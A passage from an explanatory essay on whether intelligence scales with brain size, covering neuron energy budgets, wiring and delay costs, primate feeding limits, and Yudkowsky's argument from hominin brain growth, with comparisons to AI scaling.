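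The genetic evidence is compatible with this. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews studies in which common DNA variants account for 20 to 30% of the variation in intelligence. A method that also captures rarer variants raises the figure to 54%. Selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so if the mutation account is right, rare variants should matter. However, not every rare variant is harmful, and both figures may include some effects of the homes parents provide.

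Brains may also differ in their wiring or in how well they learn. Changing how strongly each experience alters an AI model's connections can affect its final performance without adding parameters, and synapses could differ between people in a similar way. Interests also matter, because a child who spends years playing with numbers gets far more practice at mathematics than one who doesn't. Brain scans can't resolve individual synapses, and they have not found wiring differences large enough to explain most of the variation in general ability. In one sample of 73-year-olds that Deary and colleagues cite, measures of the cortex, deeper structures and white matter together explained at most 18% of it.

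*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small changes in a mind's settings, including an AI's, can bring very large gains at that level, because Einstein's brain had not had three times the training of other physicists' brains. One reply is that Einstein may have benefited from easy improvements that evolution had left unused, since there was little selection for skill at abstract physics. AI developers work directly on abstract reasoning, so they may already have made most of those improvements. Under either explanation, Einstein's ability is evidence about the effects of design and settings rather than scale.

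### How wide is the human range?

A related argument is that because human brains are so alike, the gap between the least able person and Einstein must be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a human. If so, AI should cross the human range very quickly. AI Impacts replies that mutation and selection would produce a wide range of human ability even if improving the basic design were extremely hard. Since a wide range would appear either way, we can infer little from it about how fast AI will improve.

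This reply works well against arguments from the whole range, but less well against the brain-size calculation, which uses one identified source of variation. Mutations would distort that calculation only if they both shrink brains and impair them in other ways.

The time AI took to cross the range of human performance has varied widely between tasks. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from a rating of 1300, a modest amateur level, to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs for labelling photographs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

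These times depend on the width of the range and on how quickly researchers were adding compute and improving algorithms. They also cover different stretches of skill, since an untrained person can already recognise most everyday objects but a beginner at Go can barely play. A crossing time in years can therefore measure returns to scale only if we also know how much effective compute the crossing took.

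### Would a bigger brain need a longer childhood?

The calculations so far assume that a larger brain can use its extra capacity. In *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), the theoretical physicist Claudius Gros suggests that learning time could prevent this. He starts from the rule that training compute grows as the square of a model's size. If an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would need four times as long, or 60 years. AI models also tend to improve slowly for most of their training and quickly near the end, so a person with the larger brain would lag behind others for the first 40 to 50 years. Doubling brain size might therefore have brought little evolutionary advantage, although Gros adds that energy demands could also have limited brain size.

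Sixty years seems too high even on these assumptions. A brain with twice as many neurons can also do about twice as much computation each year, because its neurons work in parallel. Four times the training would then take 30 years.

The square rule also describes how to get the best model from a given amount of compute, not how much training a model needs before its extra size helps. In the formula Epoch AI uses, a larger model has a lower loss than a smaller one trained on the same data, though more data would lower its loss further.

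Data on children also count against the idea. Under the square rule, a brain 10% larger than average would need about 18 years of learning instead of 15, so children with larger brains should do worse than their classmates and catch up only as they approach adulthood. But Pietschnig and colleagues found no difference between children and adults in how strongly brain volume correlates with IQ.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. In the scaling law, adding parameters does not reduce the data term, B/D^0.28. If brains are similar, someone with a much larger brain but an ordinary amount of experience would gain less from each further doubling of brain size, and the logarithmic figure of 5.8 SD for a tenfold larger brain would be too high. AI developers can postpone these diminishing returns by adding data along with parameters.

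## What extra neural tissue costs

A larger brain needs more energy, whatever it adds to an animal's ability. The adult human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's resting energy, and its share is higher early in life. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts it at up to half during the peak of brain development in early childhood. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) gives close to 50% for infants, and Scientific American gives 65% for newborns.

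The resources that extra neural tissue requires can keep brains small without lowering the returns to scale. But some drawbacks of size, such as the longer distances signals have to travel, make each neuron less useful and so lower the returns.

### Where the energy goes

A resting neuron holds a small electrical charge because it keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside. When the neuron fires, or when a chemical signal reaches one of its synapses, some of these ions flow across the membrane. Molecular pumps then push them back, powered by ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. This pumping uses most of the brain's energy.

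Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how rodent brains divide the energy they use for signalling. Electrical pulses took 47%. The effects of glutamate, the main chemical that excites other neurons, took 34%, and keeping cells charged at rest took 13%. One extra pulse per neuron per second would raise oxygen use by 145 ml an hour per 100 g of tissue, which is nearly 30% of what a rat's brain normally uses. They predicted that brains would save energy by keeping no more than about 15% of neurons active at once.

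Jamadar and colleagues give a different energy budget, in which synaptic transmission takes 49% of grey matter's energy, pulses only 9%, the resting charge 20% and general upkeep 11%. In white matter, signalling takes just 18%. The two budgets differ on pulses, but in both, signalling uses the largest share of grey matter's energy.

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs, which they called computation, from the energy it uses to send the result to other neurons. They estimated that computation in the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts and long-distance communication 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much.

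According to Jamadar and colleagues, a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5% above its resting level. An animal with a large brain would therefore save little energy by thinking hard only in emergencies.

### A roughly fixed price per neuron

Biologists had long expected neurons in larger brains to be bigger and to use more energy each. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested this by combining published measurements of glucose use in awake animals with her group's neuron counts.

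| Species | Neurons in brain | Glucose use per gram (µmol a minute) | Glucose use per billion neurons (µmol a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.1 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.0 |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.4 |

A gram of mouse brain uses almost three times as much glucose as a gram of human brain, but it also holds three times as many neurons. Across the six species studied, energy use per neuron varies only 1.4-fold, while the number of neurons varies 1,200-fold.

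Brains use an average of about 6 kcal a day per billion neurons. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons should use 86 × 6 = 516 kcal a day. One kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day has 86,400 seconds, so this is 25 watts.

That is probably too high. In National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb*, the anthropologist Bill Leonard estimates 250 to 300 kcal a day, or up to about 15 watts. The usual figure of 20% of the body's resting energy use also gives a lower answer. Kleiber's law, a standard rule for estimating that use, gives about 1,700 kcal a day for a 70 kg mammal, and 20% of that is 340 kcal, or 16 watts. So the human total is uncertain by a factor of nearly two. The proportionality could still hold if the measurements are too high by a similar factor in every species.

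If a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons, each neuron uses the same amount of energy in a large brain as in a small one. Suppose ability rises with the logarithm of neuron number. Doubling a human brain's neurons would add 516 kcal a day, and doubling them again would add 1,032 kcal a day for the same gain in ability. Each further gain of that size would take twice as much additional energy as the last. Because energy use per neuron is constant, these diminishing returns come entirely from the relationship between scale and ability.

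In some studies, larger brains seem to use less energy per unit of volume. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that a brain with 100 times the volume uses only about 50 times the energy. But that comparison mixes groups of mammals, and in many of them larger brains have fewer neurons per gram. In primates, whose neurons stay densely packed as brains get larger, energy use per unit of volume falls much less.

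The fixed rate of 6 kcal a day per billion neurons is based on three rodent and three primate species, and it works only for brains with the usual mix of cortical and cerebellar neurons. In Herculano-Houzel's data, a neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. At the fixed rate, an elephant's brain would need about 1,540 kcal a day. With separate rates for the two regions, its cortex and cerebellum would need only about 310 kcal, because nearly all its neurons are in the cerebellum. Cortical neurons, the ones most often credited with intelligence, use about 15.5 kcal a day per billion, and in primates that figure excludes the white matter connecting them.

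Even if energy use per neuron is constant across species, what each neuron does could still differ. A human brain has about three times as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain. If synapses are equally dense in both, a human neuron has three times as many synapses but no more energy to run them. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) finds that energy use per synapse stays nearly constant as an individual brain develops, at 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules a second in primate cortex. But it may be lower in species with larger brains. Herculano-Houzel suggests that larger neurons compensate by having fewer synapses or less active ones.

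Lower neural activity doesn't necessarily mean less thought. Scientific American points out that a signal carries more information when it could have taken more possible routes, so neurons in a large brain may be able to fire less often. Picking one option from two takes one bit of information, while picking one from a thousand takes about ten. Energy measurements alone can't show whether this gain makes up for the reduced synaptic activity.

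### Wiring and delay

If every neuron stayed connected to the same fraction of all the others, doubling the neurons would quadruple the connections. Larger brains avoid this by dividing into more modules, with dense wiring inside each one and few long links between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this division is a way of coping with size and doesn't show that the animal is smarter.

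White matter, the brain's wiring, takes up a larger share of larger brains. In 2000 Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski reported that white matter volume grows across mammals as grey matter volume to the power 1.23, so ten times as much grey matter comes with 17 times as much white matter. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* finds an exponent of 1.18 among 18 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, which gives 15 times as much white matter. With that exponent, a cortex that was half white matter would be 60% white matter after a tenfold increase in grey matter. This is a modest increase, and *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI could borrow from brains, notes that white matter uses less energy than grey.

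The rule may not be universal. Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, find that the relation between white and gray matter volume differs between groups of mammals and that brains do not keep wiring to a minimum. They attribute the relation to how the cortex folds. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* instead derives it from Rent's rule, in which engineers use the number of components in a block of a computer chip to predict how many wires leave it. This derivation also allows the exponent to vary.

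Primates limit the added volume of a larger cortex by giving up some long-range connections. *In the Light of Evolution* reports that a cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many neurons sending fibres into the white matter, and the average fibre is 1.7 times as long. If the larger cortex had stayed equally well connected, its volume should have grown about 22-fold, but it grows only a little more than tenfold.

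Losing connections saves space but could also reduce ability. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* concludes that brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size and energy use. Scientific American describes brain-imaging studies in which people with more direct routes between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memory, but the memory study had only 29 participants. Early studies of brain size were about that small and exaggerated its link with IQ, so these results deserve little weight.

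Signals also take longer to cross larger brains. Crossing an elephant's brain takes a signal more than 100 times as long as crossing a honeybee's. Thicker fibres carry pulses faster, but by Balasubramanian's figures, doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by about 40%. Doubling the speed would therefore require a fibre four times as wide, which would use four times the energy even if it were no longer. Fibres are thicker in larger brains, but not by enough to cancel the delay.

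Delay slows step-by-step thinking, but it does much less to limit how much a brain can remember or how many things it can process at once. An animal with a huge brain could think slowly and still solve problems that a smaller-brained one never would.

Packing neurons more tightly would shorten the distances, but neurons can only get so small. They fire by opening channels in their membranes, and heat sometimes opens a channel by accident. In a thick fibre, one stray channel makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in fibres about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single accidental opening can set off a pulse. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably misfire about six times a second already, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

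### What a bit costs a fly

The best direct measurements of diminishing returns in nerve cells come from fly eyes. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, compared the same type of light-sensing cell in two species of fruit fly, a blowfly and a flesh fly. They recorded each cell's voltage with a fine electrode while a light flickered at random. They took the average response to many repeats of the same flicker as the signal, and the variation between repeats as noise.

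From these they calculated how much information the cell sent. If signal and noise are equally strong at every frequency in the cell's range, the formula is

bits per second = range of frequencies × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise).

They estimated energy use from the ions leaking through the membrane, which the pumps would have to return.

The common fruit fly's cells carried about 200 bits a second in bright light, while those of the larger flies carried about 1,000. The larger flies' cells used 25 times as much energy to carry five times as much information, so each bit took about five times as much energy. Across all four species, energy use rose roughly as the information rate to the power 1.7, which means that doubling a cell's information rate more than triples its energy use. Niven and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns, though they treat the exponent as preliminary because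 they had only four species.

Maintaining capacity takes energy even when the cell isn't using it. In darkness, a photoreceptor still used about 20% as much energy as in full daylight, and the high-performance cells used about 20 times as much in the dark as the common fruit fly's. Within a single cell, each bit took less energy as the light grew brighter, because the fixed energy use was spread over more information.

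The experiment shows how energy use rises when a single cell carries more information, but a growing brain mostly adds cells. Five fruit-fly cells use five times the energy of one. If each receives different information, together they can carry about as much as one blowfly cell, which uses 25 times the energy of a single fruit-fly cell. Cells that all view the same point add less information because their signals are mostly redundant. The fly data therefore suggest that a brain can save energy by spreading its work over many low-capacity neurons. They don't imply that a brain with twice as many neurons needs more than twice the energy, and they don't measure cognitive ability.

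Like Balasubramanian, Laughlin nevertheless expects diminishing returns from whole brains too. "It becomes less and less worthwhile the more you invest in it," he told Scientific American. Whether a larger brain is worthwhile depends on the resources it needs as well as how well it performs. The article's reasons include energy and heat, which make a larger brain harder to sustain, and slow signals and lost connections, which could also make it think less well. Neither scientist offered a curve relating neuron number to ability.

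The economist Robin Hanson drew a different lesson from the same article in his blog post *Whence Better Brains?*. He guesses that more able people mostly have brain hardware that uses more energy, and that this brought large advantages only once energy became plentiful. He gives no direct evidence, but the idea is coherent, because for thousands of years the benefits of better thinking could have been too small to justify the extra food it required.

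### How animals pay

An animal can support a larger brain by using less energy for something else. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler noted that humans seemed to use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of their size, even though the human brain uses so much. They proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that the gut shrank to compensate, since it uses about as much energy per gram as the brain and is small in humans.

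In 2011, Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a smaller gut offsets the energy a larger brain uses. They compared organ sizes across 100 mammal species and found that species with relatively large brains did not have relatively small guts, nor were their other energy-intensive organs smaller. Guppies that researchers bred for larger brains did have smaller guts, so the trade-off can happen, but it isn't a general rule among mammals.

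Animals can also raise their total energy use. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that humans use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos after adjusting for body size. The 58 billion extra neurons in a human brain would need about 350 kcal a day, at 6 kcal per billion. That could account for most of the difference, but some of the extra energy may go to reproduction, because humans have babies more often than other great apes do.

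Using more energy means finding more food. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how many neurons a primate could support on raw food. Their estimates amount to the formula

neurons affordable (in billions) = (25.35 × *h* × *M*^0.526 − 70 × *M*^0.75) ÷ 6,

where *h* is hours of feeding a day and *M* is body mass in kilograms. The first term is the energy eaten, the second is the energy the body needs, and the brain gets what is left. A 24 kg primate that feeds for eight hours takes in about 1,080 kcal and spends 760 on its body. The remaining 320 kcal will support 53 billion neurons.

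As primates get larger, their energy needs rise faster than the energy they can take in per hour of feeding, so very large primates have little left over for their brains. For a gorilla's brain to reach 2% of its body mass, as in humans, it would need another 122 billion neurons and the gorilla would have to feed for more than two extra hours a day. Gorillas already feed for about eight hours a day, and occasionally ten. A 70 kg human living on an ape's raw diet would need to feed for about 9.3 hours a day, including 2.2 hours to fuel the brain.

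Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that from *Homo erectus* onwards, hominins probably couldn't have supported both their brains and their bodies on raw food. They support the primatologist Richard Wrangham's proposal that cooking removed the limit, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to chew.

The calculation is less secure than it looks. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimated how much energy primates eat per hour, rather than measuring it, by dividing each species' expected energy needs by its known feeding time. The formula would therefore be expected to give roughly the right feeding times for several of the same species. It also fits gorillas badly. It implies that eight hours of feeding a day can't sustain a primate heavier than about 115 kg, even one with no brain, but the average gorilla in the data weighs 125 kg and feeds for 7.8 hours. The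 human result also depends heavily on the assumed energy use per neuron. With Leonard's lower estimate of the brain's energy use, a human would need to feed for about 8.3 hours a day, not much more than a gorilla.

Better evidence suggests that food can be scarce enough to affect brain size. Orangutans lose weight when food runs short, and those in Borneo, where food is poorer, have smaller skulls than those in Sumatra. Cooking may well have helped hominins, but the earliest widely accepted traces of fire are about a million years old, roughly half the age of *Homo erectus*. Meat could have improved the diet earlier, though raw meat is hard to chew.

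The feeding model has no term for ability, so even a perfect version could not measure returns to scale. The gorilla's 122 billion extra neurons would require the same two hours of feeding whether they greatly improved its abilities or had no effect on them.

### Birth and childhood

A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. This restricts the size of the brain at birth more than its final size. A newborn human's brain is about 30% of its adult volume, compared with roughly 40% in chimpanzees, so a larger share of human brain growth happens after birth.

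Brain size may also be limited by how much energy the mother can supply to the fetus, an idea known as the maternal energy hypothesis. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel regard it as broadly compatible with their findings. After birth, the brain uses up to half of the child's resting energy, and other people have to supply most of the child's food.

A longer childhood also delays reproduction. While parents are feeding one dependent child, they have less food and attention for the next, and a child that matures late starts its own family late. A larger brain that slowed growth could therefore reduce the number of descendants even if it made every adult more able, because the delay affects reproduction and not what the adult brain can do.

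### Which costs carry over to a data centre

Data centres share some of these costs with animals, as the table shows. The last column marks the costs that could reduce the ability gained from extra scale.

| Cost of size | Animal | Data centre | Could lower returns to scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wiring | Yes | Yes | Yes, if units become less connected |
| Signal delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, for work done in sequence |
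| Finding and digesting food | Yes | No | No |
| Birth | Yes | No | No |
| Growth and childhood | Yes | No | No |

Data centres take time to build and AI models take time to train, but the width of a mother's pelvis and the food parents can provide don't limit them as they limit a child's brain. Developers can also copy a trained model, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

Brains and AI systems both need energy, but AI systems can get it much more easily. A human brain uses 516 kcal a day, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours. That much electricity costs about six cents at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while a human eating an ape's diet would spend more than two hours a day getting the same energy. AI systems lose much of this advantage because they use far more energy. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes brains as using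 orders of magnitude less energy for a lifetime of learning. Still, a company can buy more electricity if the resulting model earns enough to pay for it, whereas the length of the day limits how long an ape can feed.

Wiring is a closer parallel between brains and computers, because in both the cortex and computers, moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives an example in which fetching two numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a simulation of the human brain on graphics processors, reports that adding processors increased both the traffic between them and the total time spent on communication. The researchers reduced the problem by dividing the simulated neurons among the processors to balance computation against communication.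 Large brains similarly limit long-distance traffic by keeping most connections within modules.

Delay can be a bigger problem in a data centre than in a brain, because although signals travel far faster there, processors also work far faster than neurons. A pulse moving at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 cm of brain, long enough for a neuron firing 200 times a second to fire three times. Light takes a microsecond to travel through 200 metres of optical fibre, and a processor running at one billion cycles a second completes 1,000 cycles in that time. Adding processors therefore helps most when each can do a lot of work before it needs a result from another.

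## What the growth of hominin brains implies about returns

Hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, began with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's and ended with brains about three times as large. Natural selection favors a larger brain when the benefits outweigh drawbacks such as the extra energy it uses, so this growth should be evidence about those benefits. Yudkowsky argues that it rules out sharply diminishing returns. That follows if better brain design drove the growth, but food that was easier to get or a new way of life could have enlarged the brain without steep returns.

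### The equilibrium argument

The argument starts from how a body divides its energy, and has four steps.

1. Selection evens out marginal fitness returns across organs. If an extra calorie did more for reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, animals that moved calories from the brain to the immune system would leave more offspring. The shift would continue until the last calorie did equal good in both.
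2. If the returns fall sharply, a better brain design should shrink the brain. Suppose the brain uses 20% of the body's energy, and a mutation allows the same thinking on 19%. If further thinking is worth little, the animal does best to think as well as before and use the spare energy elsewhere.
3. Hominin brain design improved, yet hominin brains grew.
4. The returns therefore did not fall sharply.

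Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps can increase total spending on lighting, because they make light cheaper and people may use enough more of it to outweigh the savings. But someone whose rooms are already as bright as they want will spend less.

Yudkowsky concludes that both the cognitive return on a larger brain and the fitness return on better thinking were significant.

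The third step assumes that design improved a good deal. Yudkowsky reasons that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold were enough to make a human, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, because organ size can change quickly. Size did change quickly in the guppy experiment, but a shortage of food could have held brain size back for millions of years, so slow growth is weak evidence about design. The genetic differences between human and chimpanzee neurons are better evidence that design changed, though nobody knows how much more thinking a gram of brain came to do.

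Yudkowsky cautions that hominin brains changed in design and size together, so fossils provide almost no quantitative evidence about the effect of enlarging a brain while its design stays the same. He also doesn't treat the fourfold difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains as a cap on returns, since difficult births might have stopped further growth.

He thinks the record counts against the idea that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware, because getting from *Australopithecus* to humans did not take a brain a hundred times larger. But the returns to brain size could still be logarithmic, with two doublings supplying part of the gain and better design supplying the rest.

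### A small model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what the argument needs. Let *b* be brain size, *e* the efficiency of the brain's design and *c* the fitness cost of each unit of brain. The amount of thinking is *e·b*, and *B* is the fitness benefit it brings:

fitness = B(e·b) − c·b.

A larger brain pays until the benefit of the last unit equals its cost. Writing B′ for the slope of B, this happens when

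e·B′(e·b) = c.

A better design has two opposite effects on the left-hand side. Each unit of brain does more thinking, which makes the unit more valuable. But the animal is already thinking more, so further thinking is worth less.

With logarithmic returns, the two effects cancel exactly. Let B = k·ln(e·b), where *k* is how much thinking matters for reproduction. The benefit of the last unit is then e × k/(e·b), or k/b, which doesn't depend on the efficiency *e*. The best brain size is therefore k/c however good the design is. Better design enlarges the brain only if returns are steeper than logarithmic, and shrinks it if they are flatter.

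When brain tissue requires fewer resources (a lower *c*), there is no opposing effect, so a larger brain becomes worthwhile under any kind of diminishing returns. A rise in *k* does the same.

| Benefit of thinking, B | Best brain size | If design becomes twice as good | If tissue becomes half as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root: k√(e·b) | k²e/4c² | 2 times as large | 4 times as large |
| Logarithmic: k·ln(e·b) | k/c | no change | 2 times as large |
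| Saturating: k − k/(e·b) | √(k/(c·e)) | 0.7 times as large | 1.4 times as large |

In Yudkowsky's example, the mutation makes the design about 5% more efficient. The brain's share of energy would settle at about 21% with square-root returns, stay at 20% with logarithmic returns and fall to 19.5% with the saturating curve.

With square-root returns, a fourfold larger brain requires either a design four times as good or tissue that reduces fitness half as much per unit. With logarithmic returns, better design would not enlarge the brain at all, but tissue that reduces fitness a quarter as much per unit would enlarge it fourfold. So if better design alone enlarged hominin brains, the fitness returns were steeper than logarithmic. This holds even if each further unit of brain reduces fitness more than the last, because that increase limits how far the brain grows but doesn't change whether better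 design enlarges it.

This conclusion is about fitness, and ability could still grow logarithmically with *e·b*. If each doubling of *e·b* adds one unit of ability, and each unit of ability multiplies an animal's offspring by 1.41, then ability grows with the logarithm of *e·b* and fitness grows with its square root.

### Cheaper food or a more demanding life

The main objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that brains could have grown because *c* fell or *k* rose. Meat and cooking may have made a large brain easier to feed, and a changed way of life may have made thinking more useful. For brains to grow fourfold, *k/c* must double with square-root returns, quadruple with logarithmic returns, or rise 16-fold with the saturating curve. Growth alone is therefore compatible with all three curves. To choose between them, we would need to know how much *k* and *c* changed, which nobody has measured.

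Changes in *k* could have been large. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman suggests that IQ correlates with job success at perhaps 0.6 for scientists and doctors but only 0.2 for simple, repetitive manual work. He expects a much weaker link in animals that have no hands or that live on poor food such as grass. If the correlation were 0.05 or 0.1 for elephants and orcas, extra intelligence would add 4 to 10 times less to their fitness. The animal figures are guesses, but in the model a fourfold increase in *k* is enough to produce a fourfold larger brain with logarithmic returns and no improvement in design. Hominins might have gone through such a change when they began to use their hands for tools and hunting.

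Tools and cooking are themselves products of intelligence, so the extra food they provided is partly a return on a better brain. But once someone had learned to cook, others could copy them without having larger brains. Selection acts on the benefit a slightly larger brain gives the individual who has it, which may be much smaller than the benefit everyone got from the invention.

### Did improvement get harder?

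Because human evolution did not slow down in its later stages, Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each improvement in cognition was harder to find than the last.

However, selection on brains may have intensified, which would have kept progress steady even as improvements became harder. Yudkowsky thinks it probably did, because rivalry between humans depends on brains far more than rivalry between scorpions does. He answers this objection using population genetics. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and if it does spread, it takes about 2·ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*.

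In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, which would take 875 generations. A mutation with a 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and would take about 26,000 generations, or 600,000 years at 23 years per generation. If each improvement to the brain had brought a far smaller advantage than the one before, the brain's evolution would have almost stopped.

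This sets a minimum for the fitness gained from each mutation, but not for the ability gained. Yudkowsky mentions runaway sexual selection, in which everyone prefers the cleverest mate even if the margin is tiny. Other contests can also greatly reward a small lead. Many mutations can spread at the same time, so even weak ones can add up to noticeable change.

He also argues that diminishing returns should have produced close rivals. Millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the rest, but humans are far ahead in intelligence. If each step had been harder than the last, he reasons, chimpanzees should have had time to develop a simple language while hominins developed grammar. But humans had close rivals until recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and the gap between humans and the next most capable species looks so wide today partly because all other hominins are extinct.

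### The fossil record

Brains rot, so researchers estimate their size from the space inside fossil skulls. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives the two earliest ranges in the table. The averages for *Homo sapiens* come from *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), and the Neanderthal range combines that paper's figure with one from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*.

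| Hominin | Typical volume inside the skull |
|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* and similar species | 500–750 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus*, except the earliest | 900–1,150 cm³ |
| Neanderthals | 1,415–1,459 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens*, 300,000 to 12,000 years ago | 1,458 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens*, recent | 1,300–1,350 cm³ |

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined data on 233 specimens from 14 studies and found that hominin brains grew in two bursts, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to about 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2 million years ago and was stable between the bursts. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, plot a long-term trend through the same specimens in which brain size doubles every 1.7 million years.

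Hominin brain growth was extremely slow by the standards of evolution. If one standard deviation (SD) of brain size is 10%, the trend is about 0.0001 SD per generation. Gingerich puts the typical change from one generation to the next at 0.15 SD, more than a thousand times larger, so most changes must have cancelled out. This supports the first step of Yudkowsky's argument. Brains seem to have stayed near the size that gave the highest fitness while that size slowly increased, but this doesn't show why it increased.

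The argument also requires that larger brains benefited individuals, but average brain size could have risen because large-brained species outlasted small-brained ones. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 285 skulls covering about seven million years, separating changes within each species from differences between species while allowing for body mass and ancestry. Brains grew over time within species, and once the researchers accounted for this growth, later species did not have larger brains for their bodies than earlier ones. An older analysis that Ben-Dor and Barkai cite attributes 64 to 88% of the trend to growth within lineages.

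Püschel and colleagues also found faster growth in later species, and the fastest in Neanderthals. They regard this as consistent with feedback between brain size and culture, technology or language. The body mass data are a weakness. Of the 285 individuals, 184 had no estimate of their own, so the researchers drew values at random from those for similar individuals. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different values and got much the same result.

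*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also supports accelerating growth in brain size relative to body size, but a model in which evolution sped up without favouring larger brains fitted almost as well.

Selection may not have driven the growth. Mark Hubbe and Katerina Harvati compared six models of evolution using measurements of 87 *Homo* skulls, according to the University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026). Random change and long periods of stability explained the data much better than steady selection for larger brains. If brains reached their present size by chance, their growth would not be evidence about returns.

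Chance probably can't explain the whole increase. In the square-root model, a brain 10% larger than the best size loses only 0.24% of its net contribution to fitness, so drift could easily move brain size by that much. A brain twice the best size loses 17%, and selection would rarely let a loss that large persist. The best size must therefore have risen. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that the main phases of growth came when limits on brain size eased, partly because cultural innovation gave people access to more food. Such a change amounts to a fall in *c*, which fits the objection to Yudkowsky's argument better than the argument itself.

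### Neanderthals and the levelling-off

Yudkowsky argues that human heads have not reached a physical limit, since Neanderthal heads may have been larger. Neanderthal brains were larger than those of people today, but not clearly larger than those of *Homo sapiens* at the time. *Human brains have shrunk* gives averages of 1,459 cm³ for 14 Neanderthals and 1,458 cm³ for 136 early members of our species. The comparison depends on which skulls researchers include. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports 1,567 cm³ for ten late Neanderthals and 1,499 cm³ for 29 *Homo sapiens* of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age.

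Hominins have supported larger brains than ours, so neither food nor birth sets an absolute limit at today's average size. But we can't tell from the sizes what Neanderthals could do with their brains.

Researchers disagree about when growth levelled off. *Human brains have shrunk* finds no trend within *Homo sapiens* between 300,000 and 12,000 years ago, whereas Püschel and colleagues find growth within our species. Püschel and colleagues' adjustment for body mass may explain part of the difference. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs*, reports on a study that attributes a slowdown about 300,000 years ago to energy and climate pressures. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* instead finds faster growth from about 113,000 years ago.

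A plateau means only that further growth no longer brings a net benefit, which happens in the small model with all three curves. Plateaus can also end. Brain size barely changed between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, but then growth resumed. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution* puts the brains of late *Homo* at 42% larger than those of earlier *Homo*.

### Have human brains shrunk?

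In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues proposed that human brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that as societies grew, people could rely on knowledge held by others and so needed smaller brains. They compared this to ants, whose brain size varies with how colonies divide their work.

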